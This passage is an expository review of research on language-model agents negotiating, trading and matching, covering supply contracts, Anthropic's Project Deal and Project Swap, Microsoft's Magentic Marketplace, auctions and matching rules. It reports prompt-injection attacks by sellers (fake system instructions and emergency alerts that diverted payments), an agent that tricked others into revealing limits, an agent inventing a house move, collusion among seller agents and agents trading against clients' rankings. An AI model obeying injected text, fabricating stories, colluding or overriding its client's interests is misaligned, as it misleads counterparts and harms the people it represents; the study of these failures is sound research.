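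Liang and Xu tested this by giving one side's agent a patience of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while keeping the other at 0.9. They calculated profit using the firm's real cost of delay. For sellers whose real patience was 0.9, prompting the agent with 0.9 produced the highest average profit in all nine models. For buyers, it did so in only four. The other five did better with a lower number, although one would expect a bluffing buyer to overstate its patience. GPT-5-mini, for example, gained an average of 234 in profit from a prompted patience of 0.7.

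When the real patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt exaggerated it to 0.9. There was again no common rule for buyers. A firm would probably gain less than these results suggest, because Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results, and both agents knew both patience levels. In a real negotiation, the supplier's agent would not normally see the buyer's prompt, so changing that prompt could only work through the buyer's offers and refusals.

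Liang and Xu call prompted patience the strongest influence on the split, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. But patience, model tier, buyer type and first proposer together explained only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, with patience accounting for about 14 of those 15 percentage points. The calculation also left out the provider, which the table above shows to be important. A purchasing manager could set the patience carefully and still have little idea how any single negotiation would turn out.

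When Liang and Xu removed the written messages and let the agents exchange only numbers, the agreement rate fell only slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the differences between providers remained. The effect was larger for some models. For example, GPT-5-mini's buyer share when it negotiated against itself rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

### A competition for negotiating prompts

Liang and Xu kept the instructions fixed and changed the model, whereas *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition in which participants wrote the instructions and every agent used GPT-4o-mini. The details here come from the 2025 preprint, which reports 180,098 negotiations and 278 participants. The journal version, published in 2026, reports 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants.

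Participants could practise on the sale of a used lamp. They then took part in a preliminary round about a used table, after which they got feedback and could revise their prompts. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, so the result could not depend on which opponents it drew. The two contracts covered several issues that the parties valued differently, so both could gain by conceding one point in return for another, as with Walmart's early payments.

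The organisers scored four things:

- the value an agent claimed for itself
- the value that both sides created together
- the impression it left on the other agent, which answered a questionnaire about fairness, satisfaction and the relationship
- the number of messages it needed

An agent named NegoMate was the overall winner, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Its prompt had the model work through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before bargaining, and hide this preparation from the other side. NegoMate ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and left the second-best impression of all agents. Vaccaro and colleagues found that a prompt requiring this kind of preparation earned the most points in the contract negotiations.

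The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. Warmth was associated with more deals and better results across all the measures, while dominance helped agents claim value for themselves. A prompt can have both traits. The author of the agent "Therapist 2.0" told it to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal.

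Harsh agents had trouble reaching agreements. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. Failed talks were common overall, with agreement rates between 63% and 69% in the final round. In the contract negotiations, an agent without a deal got 500 points out of a possible 3,500. At that score, a tough agent that earned 2,600 points per deal but closed only half the time would average 1,550 points, while a milder agent that earned 2,000 points per deal and closed 80% of the time would average 1,700.

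Participants' prompts still became less warm and more dominant on average between the preliminary and final rounds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may have caused this. One of the best agents at claiming value used a technical trick that got other agents to reveal their private limits. However, it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which hurt its overall position.

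One of the competition's four measures is how the other agent rates the experience, so the scoring partly favours warmth. A firm buying carton board once from a supplier it will never deal with again may not care about that rating, and the link between warmth and completed deals is more relevant to it. That link is only a correlation, because participants chose their own prompts, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones in other ways. Jared Curhan, who helped run the competition, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

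GPT-4o-mini is also the model that accepted loss-making contracts most often in Liang and Xu's tests. The competition's organisers told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that participants' advice would determine its behaviour. A stronger model might prepare well without a prompt like NegoMate's and might be harder to trick.

Other studies disagree about how much negotiating improves with capability. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark in which models negotiate live against each other, reports that frontier agents perform at the level of MBA students. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four leading models and found that better models negotiated no better and tended to make extreme offers whatever their bargaining position. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. In Liang and Xu's data, more capable models clearly produced a larger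 total surplus and were better at avoiding losses, but a strong model's share depended on its opponent. A test that scores only the final price could easily miss the improvement.

### What tests without guardrails can show

Liang and Xu deliberately left out the controls used in commercial systems, such as approval rules, databases for checking costs and human sign-off. Pactum, for instance, advertises in *Capture savings* that clients set limits before launch and that anything outside those limits goes to the client's staff. The 19.2% therefore measures how often the weaker models signed loss-making contracts when only a written instruction was there to stop them, and is not an estimate of how often a working procurement system would do so.

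In this experiment, a few lines of ordinary code could have blocked every one of those contracts by comparing the payment with 30 times the quantity for the seller and with expected revenue for the buyer. Real firms would find the buyer's check harder because it depends on a demand forecast. If the forecast were wrong, the code could approve a bad contract, however capable the negotiating agent was.

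When a check blocks a bad contract, the firm still needs a good one. Walmart's chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. If 19.2% of them ended in a contract that failed the check, staff would have 384 cases to sort out, which would use up much of the labour the chatbot saved. For a firm using a weak model, a better model may be cheaper than more reviewers.

Most of the value that the agents lost came from contracts that would pass such a check. Excluding losses from delay, Liang and Xu found that loss-making contracts accounted for about 12% of the missing surplus and failed talks for about 24%. The remaining 63% came from contracts that were profitable for both sides but had poor terms, usually the wrong quantity. A lopsided split doesn't count as missing surplus, so a seller that keeps only 9% of the gain, as Qwen3-Max did against itself, would not be flagged.

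A firm could set tighter limits to protect its share. The food processor might forbid its agent to sell raspberries below 85, which would prevent a soft agent from selling them at 65. But if the supermarket chain has likewise set a ceiling of 75, the agents can't agree on any price.

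## Project Deal, a market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude, the company's AI model, sold belongings for 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude had to ask the owners for their price limits, whereas a food-processing company gives its costs and price limits to the agent that sells its raspberries.

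In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. Anthropic later paid this out as a gift card, plus what the person had earned and minus what they had spent.

The agents traded in Slack, the company's messaging program. Software called on them in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. No rules governed how many offers an agent could make or what happened when several buyers wanted the same item. When one agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, interested buyers bid it up to $65, so the sale became an auction, though nobody had designed it as one. Markets with fixed trading rules leave less room for this. Once trading began, the agents could not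 consult the people they represented, even to confirm a purchase.

### Four copies of one market

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know which run counted, or how the runs differed, until they had answered a survey. The run that counted was one of the all-Opus runs, and people then met to hand over the goods.

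In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Each deal has two parties, so the average participant took part in about five.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, so a person with a popular bicycle was as likely to get Haiku as Opus. If people had chosen their own model, keen traders with desirable things to sell might have picked Opus, and their good results would have been weak evidence about the model. Some people also had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results under both models, with the same goods and instructions.

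| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so the evidence that Opus made an individual item more likely to sell is weaker than the rest. The average price was about $20, so the price differences were 12% to 13% of the average. Some differences were much larger. One participant's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

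The coin toss randomized who got which model, but not which deals took place. Anthropic acknowledges that the price figures could overstate the model's effect if Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers and sellers.

The two extra deals also don't mean that giving everyone Opus would add two deals per person. The agents shared one market, so an Opus agent that found the only buyer for a desk lamp may have taken the sale from a Haiku agent. The four runs produced 782 deals in total, with 186 in the all-Opus run that counted and an average of about 199 in the three that didn't. One of those three was also all Opus, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the weaker agents reduced the total number of deals. The price advantage, by contrast, certainly came at other people's expense.

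### A disadvantage that people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also saw what they had bought and sold in each of the four runs and ranked the results. Of the 28 whose agent was Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

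Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this well, but the rankings are weaker evidence. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference.

A seller could easily miss the difference. If the bike's owner would have accepted $30, a sale at $38 leaves her $8 better off and looks fair. She would have to sell the bike twice to discover that a better agent would have got $65. A firm with thousands of similar contracts could check by copying Anthropic's method, assigning models at random and comparing the average prices.

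Participants could choose how their agent bargained, but this made little difference. One asked for an agent his colleagues would find nice, while another wanted his to open with very low offers. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect on the prices sellers got. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

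The agents did not ignore their instructions. One participant asked his agent to act like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout, pretending to wipe away tears as it haggled over the folding bike. But people chose their own instructions rather than being randomly assigned them, which weakens this comparison. Anthropic also notes a tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that prompting strategies do affect how agents perform. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same in their negotiation competition.

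### What the agents assumed

One participant came to the exchange and found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but assumed that he still needed a snowboard. This was a modelling assumption, meaning a belief about the world or the other agents on which an agent's good behaviour depends. A spending limit could not have caught the mistake, because nothing was wrong with the price. A question to him would have caught it, and with about five deals per person, asking before each one would not have been much of a burden.

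One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and a colleague's agent took a long time to settle the details. The colleague's agent blamed the delay on moving into a new place and mentioned a chair it had acquired there, but it had invented both the move and the chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online and had not fully taken on its role as an AI agent.

The agent's invented story about a house move did no harm, and the outing went ahead. In a supply contract, an agent could invent a warehouse repair instead, and the supplier might rearrange its deliveries around it. A penalty can discourage the owner of a drilling machine from reporting a false finishing time, because the owner can profit from the lie. The dog-loving agent had nothing to gain from its story, so it is unclear what a penalty would have changed.

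Project Deal tested agents in a friendly setting. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap belongings with colleagues they would see again, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Both models came from one developer, so the experiment could not detect the differences between providers that Liang and Xu found in contract negotiations.

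### Magentic Marketplace

Nobody can say how close Project Deal came to the best possible set of trades, because nobody knows how much each item was worth to each person. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Magentic Marketplace* by inventing the customers. In their simulated market, which Microsoft released as open-source software, assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses.

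A typical customer wants a Mexican restaurant that serves crispy flautas and has outdoor seating and live music. The customer's assistant searches a directory and exchanges messages with restaurants' agents, which can send priced proposals. The assistant accepts a proposal by paying it. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers also created a second market for building contractors.

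They scored each purchase with a simple formula:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items requested. If the flautas cost $11 on average, they are worth $22 to the customer. A customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12, while one who pays $9 at a restaurant without live music loses $9. Since the researchers wrote every menu and every request, they could calculate the highest total gain available.

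When each assistant received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to that maximum. Results fell when assistants had to write their own search queries, though the commercial models still did better than a shopper who knows every price but no amenities and picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better, and all of these models are behind the best of late 2026. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted every business, but this didn't improve its results.

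### The advantage of answering first

Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the decline came from the tendency of all the tested models to favor the first proposal they received. Assistants chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. By contrast, the order of the search results hardly affected the stronger models.

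Taking the first offer hurts the customer only when a better one is still on its way, which is more likely when the customer's assistant has written to many unsuitable businesses. If customers' agents buy from whoever answers first, a restaurant may also gain more from faster software than from better food or lower prices.

The bidding procedure for factory machines avoids this by making the requester wait until a time limit expires, so an offer that arrives after two seconds has no advantage over one that arrives after fifty. A marketplace could impose the same rule on assistants, but this would slow every purchase and would not help an assistant that compares offers badly.

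### Sellers who try to manipulate the buyer's agent

Project Deal's participants had little reason to cheat one another. Bansal and colleagues tested what happens when a business does, by adding manipulative text to its description in the directory. They tried five tactics:

- false credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin guide
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- warnings of food poisoning at competing restaurants
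- a fake system instruction telling customers' agents to choose this business
- a fake emergency alert saying that competitors were closed or under investigation

The last two are prompt injections, text that an attacker places where a model will read it, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. They often diverted every payment to the manipulative business when the assistant was GPT-4o or either of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. False credentials and invented reviews also worked on the two open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly resisted it, but the emergency alert had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market.

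More capable models therefore resisted the attacks better, but they were not clearly less inclined to accept early offers. Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The attacks were fixed texts, though, and the market was static, so no seller could see which tactics failed and write better ones. A real seller with a capable model could keep trying.

### Project Swap

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had agents trade books for employees in six offices. Each employee brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then traded the books. Each employee also ranked ten books, so that the researchers could score the agents by comparing their estimates of each person's taste with that person's own ranking.

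The agents ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their owners did. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is a low score for an agent with authority to make deals. With ten books, there are 45 pairs. An agent would get about 22 right by guessing, and these agents got about 27. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented, as did the agent that bought the second snowboard.

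Anthropic also reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, whereas it had not rerun Project Deal with different instructions. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that 201 employees took part and that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score by about 0.12. This makes Project Deal's finding about instructions more credible, at least for Claude models trading inexpensive goods.

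### Norms for agents that represent clients

Some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted a book their owner had ranked lower so that everybody would get one, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. These agents had instructions to consider the others. If an agent did this without its client's consent, the client could reasonably feel cheated, even if the group were better off.

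The Financial Times reported in October 2026, citing people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, that the company had asked law firms how they serve a client while dealing properly with the other side. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander's account of the report, the company has considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also weighing how often an agent should check in with its client during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

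A signed document could specify whether an agent may give up something for the sake of the group. That goes further than the mandates in AP2, which limit what an agent may buy and pay but don't cover how hard it should bargain. Such a document would not have prevented the duplicate snowboard purchase, because the owner would have had to think of excluding it in advance. Having the agent check with its owner before buying would help, but it would remove some of the convenience that makes people delegate.

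The right amount of suspicion is harder to write down. Too little leaves an agent open to fake emergency alerts, and too much could make it reject honest offers. In a negotiation, the other agent is always a peer with goals of its own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents have trouble working with such peers, though they work well together when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs.

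According to Colliander, the Project Swap researchers point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. The ranking of ten books is a simple version of such a test. A duty to seek the best price would be hard to enforce in a market like Project Deal because items such as a broken folding bike, unlike shares, have no public market price.

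Certification could set a minimum standard, but it would not make agents equally capable. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the negotiation competition, told the Financial Times that capable models could give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative. She warned that the gap in bargaining power could widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Project Deal suggests that people with weaker agents might not complain, because they might not realize they are at a disadvantage.

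Agreements between clients and their own agents also don't cover harm caused by the combined actions of many agents. A restaurant could lose most of its customers because its software answers two seconds late, even though every customer's agent acted within its instructions. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether the restaurant could reach anyone with the authority to fix the problem. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide the powers among different institutions, as existing markets do.

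## Auctions and matching rules tested with language-model traders

The agents in Project Deal had to find buyers and settle prices with almost no rules, and the sale of the ruby turned into an auction by accident. Economists who design markets look for rules that lead self-interested participants to a good collective result, so that each agent has less to work out about the others. But the proofs that such rules work assume, for example, that traders understand the rules and choose the moves that serve them best, which is not obviously true of language models.

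### The continuous double auction

In a continuous double auction, buyers can post a bid and sellers can post an asking price at any time. Everyone sees the highest bid and the lowest asking price, and a trade happens as soon as the two meet. Most large stock exchanges work this way.

Suppose two supermarket chains each want one case of frozen raspberries, and two processors each have one to sell. A case is worth 100 to chain A and 75 to chain B. Supplying one costs processor C 60 and processor D 85. At a price of 80, A wants to buy and C wants to sell, while B and D stay out. Buyers want as many cases as sellers offer, so 80 is a competitive price, as is any price between 75 and 85.

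A market's efficiency is the surplus its traders achieve divided by the maximum possible surplus. If A buys from C, they gain 40 together, the most these four traders can achieve. If A buys from D and B buys from C, each pair gains 15, so efficiency is 30/40, or 75%, even though two cases change hands instead of one.

Public prices lead the traders towards the better outcome. If B has bid 74 and D is asking 86, A can outbid B, C can undercut D, and A and C can trade without knowing anyone else's private figures.

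The economist Vernon Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) tested whether people would find the competitive price. The traders in these tests were mostly students. In the first test, 11 buyers and 11 sellers each got a card with a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. These limits implied a competitive price of $2.00, six trades and a maximum surplus of $7.50, but no trader knew these figures. The traders called out offers until no more deals followed, then began a new period with the same cards.

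In the first period the class made five trades at an average of $1.80, and by the fifth it made six at an average of $2.03. The typical distance of prices from $2.00 fell from 11.8% of that price to 3.5%. Smith recorded no trades in the fifth period by anyone who should have stayed out, so the class must have achieved the full $7.50.

Smith concluded that even small markets tend towards the competitive price if all offers are public and traders don't collude. The clearest failure among his ten tests came when only sellers could quote prices. The rules had also mattered in 1948, when Chamberlin let people walk around and haggle in pairs. Prices fluctuated and the traders missed much of the surplus, according to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*.

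Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. When the programs could not buy above their value or sell below their cost, efficiency rose to nearly 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction and not from the traders' intelligence.

Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this, because no exchange could enforce such a limit without knowing what the goods are worth to each buyer. The limit is therefore sensible behaviour built into the traders. They also show that the random traders' prices never settled and varied about five times as much as prices among human traders. The objection is sound, but a firm knows its own limit and can impose it on its agent as a guardrail. Gode and Sunder's result suggests that an agent with that limit and no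 other skill might be enough for an efficient market, though not for a stable price.

### Language models in Smith's market

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's first test with language models in place of people. They used GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which are behind the best models of late 2026. Each market had 22 copies of one model and ran for five rounds, and was repeated ten times per model. A round had 300 turns. In each turn, software picked an agent at random and let it post a price, which counted only if it improved on the best standing offer from the agent's side of the market. Agents saw the history of offers and were told to maximise profit and respect their price limit.

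These are the results for the fifth round, when traders had the most experience:

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Distance from $2.00 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's class | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

No model's market converged fully, and only GPT-5.4-mini's prices moved clearly towards $2.00 over the five rounds. Average efficiency across the rounds was 87% for GPT-5.4-mini, 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.4.

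GPT-5.4 lost so much because its agents improved their offers one cent at a time and rarely accepted a price until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Closing a $1.00 gap in one-cent steps takes about 100 turns, a third of the round, so the round ended before many profitable trades could happen. Gode and Sunder's random programs made big jumps and probably avoided this delay by accident. GPT-5.4-mini's buyers also made big jumps, with nearly 40% of their improvements exceeding 25 cents.

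Struski and colleagues caution against concluding that more capable models make worse traders, because they did not design the experiment to measure the effect of model size. Reluctance to close a deal can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini's agents accepted wider gaps than GPT-5.4-mini's, about 50 cents on average, and still completed fewer trades.

The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because Smith called for final offers once or twice before closing each period, while the agents were told that orders were capped but not what the cap was. An agent that doesn't know when the market closes can't judge the risk of waiting. Announcing a closing time would be an easy change to test. The researchers accept that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but argue that a slow market wastes surplus in the meantime.

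Smith's other condition, the absence of collusion, may also fail. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 sellers that could message each other asked for more than the competitive price.

### Auctions that reward honesty

It is hard to say what GPT-5.4 should have done instead. *An `Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (2026) notes that economists have no theory of rational behaviour for this kind of double auction. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that any prices and allocations a repeated double auction keeps returning to are competitive. But the proof assumes that traders bid their true limits, so it doesn't cover traders who bid differently in the hope of a better price.

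Other protocols give each participant a best move. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a case of raspberries is worth 100 to a chain, and the highest rival bid is 80. The chain can win with any bid above 80 and will pay 80, so bidding 90 instead of 100 saves nothing, while bidding 75 gives up a gain of 20. Bidding above 100 changes the result only if a rival also bids more than 100, and then the chain pays more than the case is worth to it. The chain should therefore bid 100 whatever the others do.

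A protocol is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The guarantee assumes that bidders know their own value, care only about their own gain and don't collude.

A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, is not strategy-proof. Bidders have to bid below their value, and how far below depends on their rivals. In a textbook case with n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times the bidder's value, so a chain with a value of 100 should bid 80 against four rivals and 90 against nine. Its agent has to make assumptions about those rivals, which it would not need to do in a second-price auction.

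Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with people in these auctions. They estimated from published experiments that people's bids miss the theoretical bid by about 6% in second-price auctions and 25% in first-price ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made larger errors in first-price auctions. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, bid almost exactly the theoretical amount in both, while the small Llama-3-8B made errors several times larger than people's. Capability clearly helped here, unlike in Smith's market.

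The auction format also affects bidding errors. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. The incentives are much the same as in a second-price auction, but the decision is easier. A bidder with a value of 100 who leaves at 70 gets nothing, and staying until the price reaches 100 can't leave the bidder worse off than that. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains that a bidder making a sealed bid has to compare strategies case by case. Shah and colleagues found that every model with enough usable bids made smaller errors in the ascending auction.

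### Deferred acceptance

Some allocations have no price. Schools don't auction places, and most countries forbid the sale of kidneys. Matching rules work from rankings instead. The best known is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose three trainees apply to three food companies, each with one post:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
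| Ada | Bakery | Dairy | Cannery |
| Ben | Bakery | Cannery | Dairy |
| Cem | Dairy | Bakery | Cannery |
| Bakery | Cem | Ben | Ada |
| Dairy | Ada | Cem | Ben |
| Cannery | Ada | Ben | Cem |

1. Ada and Ben apply to the bakery, and Cem applies to the dairy. The bakery provisionally keeps Ben and rejects Ada. The dairy keeps Cem.
2. Ada applies to the dairy, which prefers her and drops Cem.
3. Cem applies to the bakery, which prefers him and drops Ben.
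4. Ben applies to the cannery, which accepts him. Nobody is left without a post, so the provisional matches become final.

The result is stable because no trainee and company would both prefer each other to their current matches. Ada and Cem would both like to swap, so it isn't the best possible result for the trainees. But if they swapped, Ben and the bakery, which prefers Ben to Ada, would want to abandon their matches for each other. Here, a designer has to choose between stability and efficiency for the trainees.

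Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that applies. The Boston mechanism, named after the city that used it to assign school places, makes each acceptance final immediately. Under that rule, if Ada ranks the companies honestly, she loses the bakery to Ben, finds the dairy already full and ends up at the cannery. She can get the dairy by falsely ranking it first. Alvin Roth proved that no rule can guarantee a stable matching and be strategy-proof for both sides, so deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof for the companies.

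### Matching rules with language-model agents

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested five matching rules with five agents on each side. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or on GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. The researchers described the same problem as a job market, high-school admissions or nursery places, and ran 100 trials in each setting. Every agent knew everyone's true rankings, which makes it easier to find a lie that would get them a better match. Under the matching rules, only the applicants had a decision to make, which was what ranking to submit. For comparison, the researchers also let agents negotiate freely for up to 30 rounds.

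Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Free negotiation with randomly assigned conversation partners never did so in more than 60% of trials. Agents that chose their own partners did better and reached 99% or 100% in a few settings, but usually stayed below 70%.

The agents were also more honest than people. In the two sets of preferences that allow a direct comparison, 95% of agent applicants reported their true ranking under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% of people in an earlier experiment. In random serial dictatorship, where applicants pick in random order and honesty is also the best strategy, 99% to 100% of agents were honest, compared with 40% to 60% of people in other studies that used different instructions. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents lied often and tended to benefit from it. Hoshino and colleagues conclude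 that strategy-proof rules work more as their designers intended with language models than with people, and that rules that can be manipulated may be riskier.

A third strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, fits this conclusion less well. Each applicant points to a favourite company, each company points to its favourite applicant, and every applicant in a closed loop gets the company they pointed to. In the example, Ada points to the bakery, the bakery to Cem, Cem to the dairy and the dairy to Ada, so Ada and Cem both get their first choice. Applicants do best under this rule by being honest about their preferences, but Gemini agents were honest only about 70% to 90% of the time. They were more honest under a modified form of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof, while GPT-5.2 agents were more honest under top trading cycles.

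The agents may have misunderstood the more complicated procedure or tried to be too clever. Some named a rule and its best strategy in their reasoning without any hint in the prompt, so they may be honest partly because they read about these rules in training. They might do less well with a newly invented rule. Wording also affected honesty, which the theory doesn't predict. Agents were about four percentage points less honest in the job market story than in the other two, mostly because of GPT-5.2.

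Language models did worse than people in Smith's market and better than people in deferred acceptance. A plausible reason is that an applicant makes one decision with a provably best answer, while a trader in Smith's double auction has to judge how long to hold out. Liang and Xu found a similar pattern in supply contracts, where stronger models chose better quantities but did not always get a larger share of the gain.

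### The limits of any protocol for two traders

With a strategy-proof rule for ordinary sales, two firms would not need to haggle. Each firm's agent would truthfully report the most its firm would pay or the least it would accept, and the rule would set the price. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any such rule must lack some other desirable property.

Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each knows only its own figure, and the two figures are independent of each other. Each figure can lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. Both sides maximise their own expected gain. Under these conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium with all three of these properties:

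- the sale happens whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider has to put in money

Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value for a case of raspberries can each be anything from 40 to 120, with every figure equally likely. A rule can make honest reporting the best choice for both sides by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Each side's report affects whether the sale happens, but not the price that side pays or receives. But if the cost is 60 and the value is 100, the buyer pays 60, the seller receives 100, and someone else has to supply the other 40.

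The average subsidy would be about 13 per pair of traders, equal to the average gain from trade. No other rule can complete every worthwhile sale with a smaller subsidy unless some traders expect to lose by taking part. Each side must earn at least as much by reporting its true figure as by reporting a false one, and in this example those earnings add up to twice the gain from the sale.

Without a subsidy, some sales that would benefit both sides have to fail. In one protocol, the buyer and seller each write down a price and trade halfway between the two. With these ranges, it has an equilibrium in which a buyer with a value of 100 writes about 87 and a seller with a cost of 60 writes about 73, so they trade at 80. A buyer with a value of 75 writes 70, which is below that seller's price, so the sale fails although it would have created a gain of 15. On average, this equilibrium captures 84%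 of the possible gain, and no unsubsidised protocol can do better in this case.

More capable agents can't avoid the loss, because the theorem already assumes that both sides play perfectly. Several rounds of haggling can't avoid it either, and may just turn it into delay. Changing the conditions can help. If both sides know that the seller's cost is never above 70 and the buyer's value is never below 80, a fixed price of 75 is always acceptable to both. In a double auction with many traders, each has little influence on the price and so little reason to misstate its cost or value, which makes the loss smaller. Two firms could also agree to use agents that always report honestly, but each would then gain by secretly replacing its own agent with one that bluffs.

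## Ordering agents in a four-company supply chain

Two firms negotiating a price each have a reason to hide what they know, but companies in a supply chain can fail to coordinate even when they all want the same thing. The standard demonstration is the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play it in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*.

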